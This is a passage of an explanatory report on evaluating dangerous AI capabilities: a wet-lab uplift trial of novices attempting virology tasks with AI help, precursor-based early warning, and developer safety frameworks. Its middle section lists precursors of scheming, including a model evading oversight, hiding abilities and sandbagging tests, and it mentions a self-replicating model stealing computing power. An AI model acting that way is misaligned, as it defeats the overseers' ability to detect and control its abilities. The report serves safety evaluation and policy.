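|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

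Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. The P-value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, about three trials in four would produce a result at least this favourable to AI.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63% (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so one result at this level is only suggestive.

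The AI group also got further within the tasks. The researchers divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last one in cloning. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a few more people starting a task can put a group ahead at every step. Still, the pattern resembles the result of the trial in which novices attempted hacking challenges, where AI helped most with the opening questions.

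### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They expected 58.5% of people without AI to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but the actual figures were 18% and 12%.

With so few successes, a real effect is hard to tell from luck. If AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the completion rate would rise from 6.6% to 12.3%. The average trial of this size would then have five successes in one group and nine or ten in the other, and a few lucky or unlucky participants could easily hide the difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate to about 17%.

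The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The trial is more informative about the absolute completion rate. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%, so even with these models, fewer than one in five such novices would complete the core tasks.

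The researchers fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a moderate drop in the success rate as well as a large increase, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results.

Modest gains on each task could compound into a large gain overall. If AI raised success 1.42-fold on each of three independent tasks, the rate of completing all three would rise 2.9-fold. The statistical model's estimate for the core sequence is only 1.32-fold. Gains compound fully only if every task improves and the successes are independent, but cloning did not improve, and the same people tended to succeed at several tasks.

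### More completions than the product baseline predicts

Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks predicts that 2.0% of the AI group and 1.2% of the internet group would complete all three. The observed rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, respectively.

Part of this gap comes from the trial's design. Only people who had passed cell culture could attempt virus production, so the success rate for virus production already includes cell culture, and multiplying by the cell culture rate as well counts that step twice. Multiplying only the rates for cloning and virus production gives 2.8% with AI and 2.2% without, or about four people in the whole trial, compared with the nine who completed the sequence.

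The rest of the gap suggests that the same people tended to succeed at more than one task. Of the 23 who produced the virus, 9 (39%) also succeeded at cloning, compared with 17% of all participants. Dropouts explain little of this, because the same calculation for people who attended regularly still predicts only four or five completions. Differences in ability probably explain more. Participants who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture, and the researchers' statistical models predicted the results much better when they included a skill level for each participant.

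The average novice's performance is therefore a poor guide to what the most capable novices could do. Someone who sets out to make a virus may be more talented or persistent than the average volunteer, and a group of attackers could give each task to whoever is best at it.

However, the researchers kept the tasks in the core sequence separate, partly for safety, and nobody had to use the product of one task in the next. Participants also did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and the cloning task was simpler than real cloning often is. Some of the nine might have failed if they had needed to do everything in one continuous project.

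Time also limited the participants. They could retry as often as they liked, but a failed laboratory attempt can use up days, while a hacking agent can often retry within seconds. The typical member of the internet group needed 45 days to pass cell culture, which left about a week for virus production. The typical member of the AI group needed 31 days, which left about three weeks. A longer trial might therefore have produced more completions in both groups, and perhaps a clearer difference between them.

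### Wrong advice as well as unpractised hands

One interpretation of the trial is that the models had enough information but the novices lacked *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people gain by doing something and find hard to put into words. The participants' views fit this. Both groups named YouTube, where they could watch someone work, as their most helpful resource. As the trial went on, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more.

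But the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the cloning task for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, using the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Before the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

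According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the correct ones. Only 12 succeeded, which made the physical work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several options, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked.

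The success rate for the physical work is 21% if 12 of 56 people succeed, but 41% if 12 of 29 do. People could pass the original component test of planning without being able to plan, which made the next component, the physical work, look harder than it was.

A better model might have given all 60 people a workable plan. If 41% of them had then succeeded, 32% of the AI group would have completed the cloning task instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found a good plan may also have been better with their hands. Even if the completion rate for the core sequence also doubled, it would be about 10%, and another trial of the same size would probably not detect the improvement.

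Some participants may also have prompted the models poorly. Members of the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a model what has gone wrong. Those who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. The trial gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, which Hong and colleagues suggest may have been too little. The novices had to elicit the models' abilities themselves, so the trial measured what these people could get from the models. A practised user might have got more.

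### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | AI and internet |
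|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were furthest from the result, even for people without AI. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, but there were only 17 of them, so the differences between the groups are uncertain.

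The forecasters predicted that AI would raise novices' completion rate from 12% to 27%. The trial clearly contradicts the 27% figure. The evidence against the predicted effect of AI is less clear, because a 2.25-fold increase falls within the trial's wide interval for the ratio, which extends to 2.62. AI could still double a novice's chances if they were small to begin with.

Forecasters did not change their estimates of the danger much. In the first survey, their median estimate of the probability of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimates, 30 leaving them unchanged and 9 raising them. Parry and colleagues also asked about repeats of the trial with newer models. The median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

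### Why AI helped more on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger benefit in the same period, with models of the same generation. Novices worked on difficult biology problems on a computer, some with AI and some with only the internet, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, an increase of about 3.5-fold. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices without AI.

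The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Participants in the computer study only had to give an answer, so they could succeed by passing on what the model wrote. In the laboratory, participants had to act on the answer, and an error in any later step could ruin the experiment. The computer study also used problems that someone had already written down clearly, so participants did not have to notice and describe what went wrong.

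Even in tasks done on a computer, novices did not make full use of the models' knowledge. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% by itself, but novices with AI scored 25%. Many participants checked the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Checking can lower a novice's score when the model is right more often than the novice, though it is generally a sensible habit.

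For one task in the computer study, a long virology problem, the researchers gave all participants the scientific paper it was based on. The AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%, so AI brought no visible gain once everyone had the key source. Much of AI's benefit on other tasks may therefore have come from finding information. That would fit the laboratory trial, where AI helped people start tasks more than finish them. But this is weak evidence, because participants accidentally received an incomplete version of the problem and models sometimes refused to help with it.

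Other studies do not settle how much of the benefit carries over to physical work. AISI's December 2025 trends report describes models that answer troubleshooting questions better than people with PhDs and can use tools to design workable protocols, but these are also desk tasks. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies, including AISI's and a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, as small or short. A pilot with about ten people is too small to measure a moderate effect, though it can reveal problems with a study's design.

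### People who already have the practical skills

Novices may be the wrong people to test. A trained biologist already has the practical skills that the participants lacked, so good advice could be all they need. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose success at each of three independent tasks requires a correct plan and correct execution, and AI raises the chance of a correct plan from 40% to 80%. A novice executes a correct plan successfully 40% of the time, and a trained person 90% of the time. AI would then raise the chance of succeeding at all three tasks from about 0.4% to 3% for the novice, and from about 5% to 37% for the trained person.

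| Person | One task, without AI | One task, with AI | All three, without AI | All three, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 16% | 32% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Trained person | 36% | 72% | 4.7% | 37% |

AI multiplies both people's chances of completing all three tasks by eight. The novice's chance rises by 3 percentage points, which a trial with 77 people in each group would probably miss, while the trained person's rises by 33 points. A trial could therefore find little or no effect among novices even if AI greatly helps people with some training.

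The calculation gives both people the same chance of a correct plan without AI, which favours the objection. Trained people usually plan better than novices, so AI might have less to add. There are also far fewer trained people, and they could do harm without AI if they wanted to. Measuring how much AI adds to their abilities would take experiments, which METR warns would be substantially harder to run than the novice trial. Experts are difficult to recruit, especially in teams. Success is also harder to define if the work is new research instead of an established procedure.

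### Newer models and slow trials

The models that participants mainly used date from the first half of 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants and cope better with badly written prompts. Both improvements should help novices, so the 2025 result probably understates what novices could do with current models. It is unclear by how much, because better advice removes only some of the causes of failure.

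Evaluators struggle to run trials fast enough to keep up with such changes. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it ran. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check cheaper tests, which evaluators can repeat for every model. One widely used set of biology questions cost an estimated $2.9 million to make, so the cost of a trial is less of an obstacle than it seems.

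Some of the cheaper tests now resemble laboratory work more closely. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw data from routine experiments, including the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that exam-style questions tend to leave out. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test, using harmless organisms, of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. Both tests cover more of the composite task than the Virology Capabilities Test does, but neither includes physical work by a person.

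Physical skill may also become less necessary. The trial did not let participants use laboratory robots, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to predict what people could do with tools that automate laboratory work. If someone could send a model's instructions to an automated laboratory, a novice would no longer have to do the physical work, just as a self-replicating model that steals computing power does not have to pass an identity check. An evaluator who relied on novices' clumsiness to rule out danger would then also have to show that people could not use an automated laboratory instead.

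## When a precursor can give early warning

A model's first success on an expert-level hacking challenge would have given at most about a year's warning of a full simulated attack, but nobody could have known in advance how long the warning would be. A developer who wants warning of the next dangerous ability has to choose which precursor to watch, how often to test for it and what to do when it appears, before anyone has seen that ability.

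Pistillo and Stix want developers to make these choices early and share the results. In 2024, when they were writing, developers often disclosed a model's dangerous abilities only when they released it, which left governments and outside researchers little time to respond. Pistillo and Stix propose that developers break each dangerous ability into precursors, rank these by how close they are to the danger, and tell a government body such as AISI as soon as a test detects one. They took the idea from event-tree analysis in nuclear safety, which traces how one event leads to another and eventually to an accident.

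Their example is *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The precursors run roughly in this order:

1. The model can reason about itself and achieve goals.
2. It can reason that others can affect it and may have ways of overseeing it.
3. It can reason that its goals differ from theirs and that it could pursue its own covertly.
4. It can reason that discovery would make success less likely, and that it needs to evade or weaken the oversight.
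5. It can achieve goals covertly, hide its abilities and pretend during tests to have the intended goals.
6. It can do these things even under strong oversight.

The order is plausible, since a model can't reason about weakening oversight unless it can reason that others affect it. The steps between the first and fifth would give the most useful warnings. Any capable agent can achieve goals, so an alarm at the first step would always be on. At the fifth step, a model could defeat the alarm by failing the test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

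Pistillo later proposed that all developers adopt one standard list of precursors, because companies' own thresholds were often too vague for outsiders to check. OpenAI's early test, for example, was whether a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. Pistillo considers the objection that such a list is impractical because abilities change quickly, experts may never agree on which abilities lead to which others, and an international standard usually takes about three years to develop. Pistillo replies that companies could begin with the precursors they agree on, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and leave the formal standard for later. That would save time, but experts can agree on a precursor that turns out to be unnecessary. They might well have agreed that a model must pass identity checks to replicate itself, even though a model that steals computing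 power can skip them.

### What a warning depends on

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart list what must be true for precursor tests to show that further development is safe. Four of their assumptions matter most here:

- **Necessity.** A model cannot gain the dangerous ability without the precursor.
- **A valid proxy.** The test measures the precursor and not something else.
- **Elicitation.** The testers bring out the precursor if the model has it.
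- **A long enough gap.** Enough development separates the precursor from the danger for a test to fall between them and for people to act.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that some abilities appear in a predictable order. For example, a model will probably write basic programs before it writes complicated code with a hidden back door. But they know of no general method for establishing which ability will come first, and conclude that developers cannot currently give a rigorous justification for assuming that a precursor must appear before the dangerous ability. It is no safer to assume that testing will elicit the abilities a model has, because some image models could draw small blue circles long before an ordinary prompt revealed it.

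A precursor that a dangerous ability requires can't arrive after it, but the two can arrive together. Barnett and Thiergart's companion paper describes how a third factor might produce both at once, or a better elicitation method might suddenly improve both. The harness that brought Claude Sonnet 5 close to Claude Mythos in Booz Allen's tests shows how quickly a change outside the model can matter. In such cases, testing more often would not give earlier warning, because there is no gap between the precursor and the danger.

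A precursor can give useful warning without being necessary. If models nearly always solve hard isolated hacking challenges some months before they complete attacks, solving the challenges is a good warning sign, even if a few attacks don't require the skills they test. Pistillo and Stix's "but for" definition, under which a precursor must be necessary, is therefore stricter than early warning requires, though it is needed to infer that a model lacks the dangerous ability because it lacks the precursor.

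Two further assumptions in *Declare and Justify* concern the length of the gap. Developers must track everything that makes models more capable, including better algorithms, better data and more computing power, and forecast what those inputs will produce. A good record of past forecasts would help, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers had none and that there may be few generations of models left in which to build one.

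How much a missed warning matters depends on the threat. If the threat is criminals misusing a model, a developer who misses the precursor can still detect the dangerous ability itself before release. If the threat is the model acting against its developers, testing the finished model may be too late, because training it and using it inside the company already create the risk.

### How often a test comes in time

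Suppose a dangerous ability arrives four months after its precursor, and a developer tests for the precursor every six months. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, the chance that a test falls inside the four-month gap is 4/6, or two in three. The other third of the time, the dangerous ability arrives before anyone has detected the precursor, even if the test never misses a precursor that is present.

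Detection is useful only if enough time remains to act on it. If the developer needs three months to build safeguards, the test has to fall in the first month of the gap, and the chance of that is one in six. In general, if the gap is *g*, the safeguards take *s* and tests are *T* apart, the chance of a warning in time is

$$P = \frac{g-s}{T}$$

The chance is zero if *s* is longer than *g*, and certain if *g* − *s* is at least as long as *T*. With a four-month gap, the chances are:

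| Time between tests | A test falls inside the gap | In time, if safeguards take three months | In time, if safeguards take one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 67% | 17% | 50% |
| Three months | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| One month | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Preparing safeguards in advance can help as much as testing more often. A developer who keeps the six-month schedule but cuts the time needed for safeguards from three months to one raises the chance of a timely warning from 17% to 50%. If safeguards still take three months, the developer can be certain of a timely warning only if the precursor appears at least nine months before the danger. The isolated hacking challenges, with their lead of up to a year, might have met that standard, but if faster progress shortens the lead to seven months, the chance falls to 67%.

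The calculation treats progress as continuous, but developers often test finished models that arrive months apart. If one model lacks both the precursor and the dangerous ability and the next has both, testing the finished models every month would give no earlier warning. The developer would have to test versions saved during training. Claude Opus 4.6 came out three months after Opus 4.5 and was about five times as likely to complete Palisade's replication task, so a precursor and the dangerous ability could easily both appear between two releases.

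OpenAI ran short of time in August 2026. Its framework has two levels of danger, High and Critical, and the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for hacking. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after a few days of results from the model that became GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new, stricter security requirements. Much of that work was still on hold eleven days later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and was holding back its largest planned training run. The break-in at Hugging Face had contributed to these decisions.

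Despite the High rating, OpenAI had not finished the safeguards it would need at the next level, so it gained time by slowing development. A pause adds lead time because a model does not acquire new abilities while its training is stopped. But it does not delay a competitor's model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this as a reason for not committing to its strictest recommendations unilaterally, because if only careful developers pause, the least careful ones determine how fast AI advances.

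### Forecasting an ability from inside the network

Developers could plan better if they could use a precursor to predict when an ability would arrive. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when small language models would acquire one simple skill, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The models acquire this skill suddenly, some time after they form an attention pattern focused on the previous token, so Howe used that pattern as the warning sign.

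Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They acquired the skill 5,650 to 7,400 steps into training, and the runs with earlier alarms almost always acquired it earlier. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of the run. An alarm based on the model's overall prediction error ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the jump while it was happening.

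A forecast also needs a margin of error. Howe used half of the runs to set an interval 300 steps wide, and the skill appeared within it in all 15 remaining runs. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new kinds of runs. The skill appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

The delay between the alarm and the skill did not stay fixed when Howe changed the speed of training. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network, more than doubled the delay. The ratio between the step at which the skill arrived and the step at which the alarm went off was steadier. Across 80 runs it was about 1.19, and nearly always between 1.11 and 1.36. Howe noticed this ratio only after collecting those runs, so the real test was five new runs with another learning rate. All five fell within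 the range, but a sample that small is compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

If the same ratio held for a large commercial model, and the alarm went off on day 60 of training, the ability would appear around day 71, probably between days 67 and 82. That would leave enough time to stop the run, but not to build safeguards that take three months.

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn the skill, either because their data contained no repetition or because the network had too few layers. The alarm did not go off for these models. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token helps with ordinary prediction, even when nothing repeats. In ten runs where the models still could not learn to copy, the alarm went off every time.

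The remedy was to also require a slight improvement in copying itself at the same moment. The combined alarm gave no false alarms in either kind of language, and in the new language it gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Across all the tests, the appropriate alarm did not go off in any of the 33 models that could not learn the skill, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

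The failure in the new language is also a reason to be cautious about component tests. A skill that is useful for many purposes will appear whether or not the dangerous combination follows. Developers train models to program for commercial reasons, for example, so progress in programming alone is weak evidence of when a model will be able to attack a network.

Howe states that the results do not establish that the method would work for the most advanced models. Researchers know which internal pattern precedes copying, but they don't know the equivalent pattern for most abilities that worry them. Developers also usually train one large model at a time, without comparison copies that are blocked from learning the ability, so they can't measure how often an alarm would be false. Howe suggests that they build a collection of such blocked models. They would also have to recheck the alarm whenever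 they changed the training method. In related experiments on image classifiers, the alarms Howe had tuned to avoid false positives failed worst after such a change.

An older method needs no knowledge of the network's internal workings. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues proposed fine-tuning small models on a task they cannot yet do, which makes the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. They varied the amount of fine-tuning data and extended the trend back to zero to estimate how large a model must be to do the task without fine-tuning. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.

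Fine-tuning can help a developer decide whether to train a larger model, while Howe's alarm signals when to stop a run already in progress. Fine-tuning requires examples of the task, which are easy to collect for school mathematics but dangerous to assemble for weapons work. Because models of the same size can differ by chance, a forecast based on size may be right on average but wrong for the model a developer actually trains.

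### What developers' policies rely on

Anthropic tried to set the gap in advance in its 2023 policy, which called for a "6× buffer". A model that passed as safe was supposed to stay below the danger level even after a sixfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The company also tested its models every three months. Reviewing the first year in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in writing.

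In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates and lengthened the interval between tests to six months, because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In the example with a four-month gap and three months for safeguards, doubling the interval halves the chance of a timely warning, from 33% to 17%. To make up for this, the less frequent tests would have to be at least twice as likely to detect the precursor.

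Anthropic's thresholds now describe whole outcomes. For AI research, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of progress. Every three to six months, the company publishes a report arguing how dangerous its models are, and it can use any relevant evidence. It acknowledges that thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure might be sensible. These would, in effect, be precursors.

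Anthropic's February 2026 report relied on a different kind of precursor, treating AI research as an early proxy for research in every field. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so the risk of catastrophe from automated research of any kind was very low. This argument works only if dangerous research in other fields is no easier to automate than AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One difficulty, described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, was that models had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy.

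A test that every new model passes can no longer give warning of a dangerous ability or rule one out. By August 2026, Anthropic's most concrete tests had this problem. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is less confident in its latest assessment because those tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

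A developer can respond to this loss of confidence by acting as if the danger had arrived. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer confidently rule out, based on its tests, that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. The result of that summer's trial with novices suggests the protections may have been premature for laboratory work, but the trial was too small to settle the matter. If Anthropic had waited for a trial to prove the danger, it would have released several more models without the protections.

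OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also defines its thresholds by outcomes but tests for them largely through proxies. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model, and reaching a preset score suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold. If OpenAI's safety advisers want more evidence, they can ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. In biology, the tests cover information needed at five stages, from the first idea to the release of a biological agent. OpenAI treats any capability it elicits as a lower bound on what the model can do.

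The framework also separates leading indicators, which come before a danger, from lagging indicators, which confirm it. For AI that improves itself, the leading indicator is an agent better than any human research scientist. The lagging indicator is several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. Anyone who waited for the lagging indicator would confirm the danger but lose those months. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework and cover training as well as release.

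Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, explicitly relied on a safety buffer, as Barnett and Thiergart note. A 2025 revision kept the idea as alert thresholds, which are supposed to show that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, asks the developers who sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for abilities the tests failed to bring out and for improvements made after testing. The code also calls for lighter tests at set points between full assessments, which shortens the interval *T* without requiring a full assessment each time. But a margin's reliability depends on the estimate of how fast a model will cross it, and Anthropic abandoned its fixed buffer because it lacked such an estimate.

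### Bottlenecks and simulations

The Frontier Model Forum divides tests of dangerous abilities into *bottleneck assessments* and *threat simulations*. A bottleneck assessment checks whether a model can help with a step that currently holds attackers back, such as troubleshooting a virus experiment. A threat simulation has the model, or a person using it, work through a realistic version of the harmful task. Each supports a different conclusion:

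| Kind of test | What success supports | What failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck assessment | This step no longer offers reassurance | The model cannot do the task, if the step is necessary on every route and the test brought out the skill |
| Threat simulation | The model can do the task, at least under similar conditions | The model probably cannot do this version of the task with this harness and these helpers |
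| Precursor test | It is time to prepare for the danger | Development can continue until the next test, if the gap is longer than the interval plus the time to act |

Bottleneck assessments are most informative when a model clearly fails them, while simulations are most informative when it succeeds. A model may fail a simulation only because it could not get past one step, or because the simulated network had better defences than an attacker would actually face.

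Simulations that depend on people also tend to have few participants. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to design a new chemical or biological weapon. According to an outside review by MCNAIR, most of the case for this rests on the model's poor judgement and advice in exercises with human testers, which may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If each expert had a one-in-five chance of finding a way to get serious help from a model, there would be a 51% chance that all three missed it and an 11% chance that all of a group of ten did.

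### Frequent cheap tests and rare thorough ones

The usual reply to these criticisms is that imperfect precursor tests are still cheaper and earlier than tests of the whole task. The lead-time calculation supports this. If the gap is again four months and safeguards take three, a flawless test every six months gives a timely warning 17% of the time. A crude monthly test that detects the precursor on 60% of attempts does so 60% of the time, because one monthly test always falls in the first month of the gap.

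The crude test also gives more false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. The developer should therefore investigate an alarm before imposing restrictions. But in this example, if the investigation takes a month and the developer waits for the result before starting on safeguards, no time is left. Under its framework, OpenAI avoids this delay by starting work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

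Barnett and Thiergart agree that developers should run such tests even when they can't justify the assumptions behind them, but object to using the results as proof of safety. They think regulators should require developers to publish and defend their assumptions, and should halt development if the defence is inadequate. They also think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, so a regulator who accepted their argument would have to stop any developer whose case for safety rested on such tests.

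Pistillo and Stix would use precursors mainly to decide when to share information and step up oversight, which requires much weaker evidence than deciding that a model is safe. Telling AISI about a precursor that turns out to be irrelevant does little harm, but releasing a model without safeguards because that precursor was absent could be disastrous.
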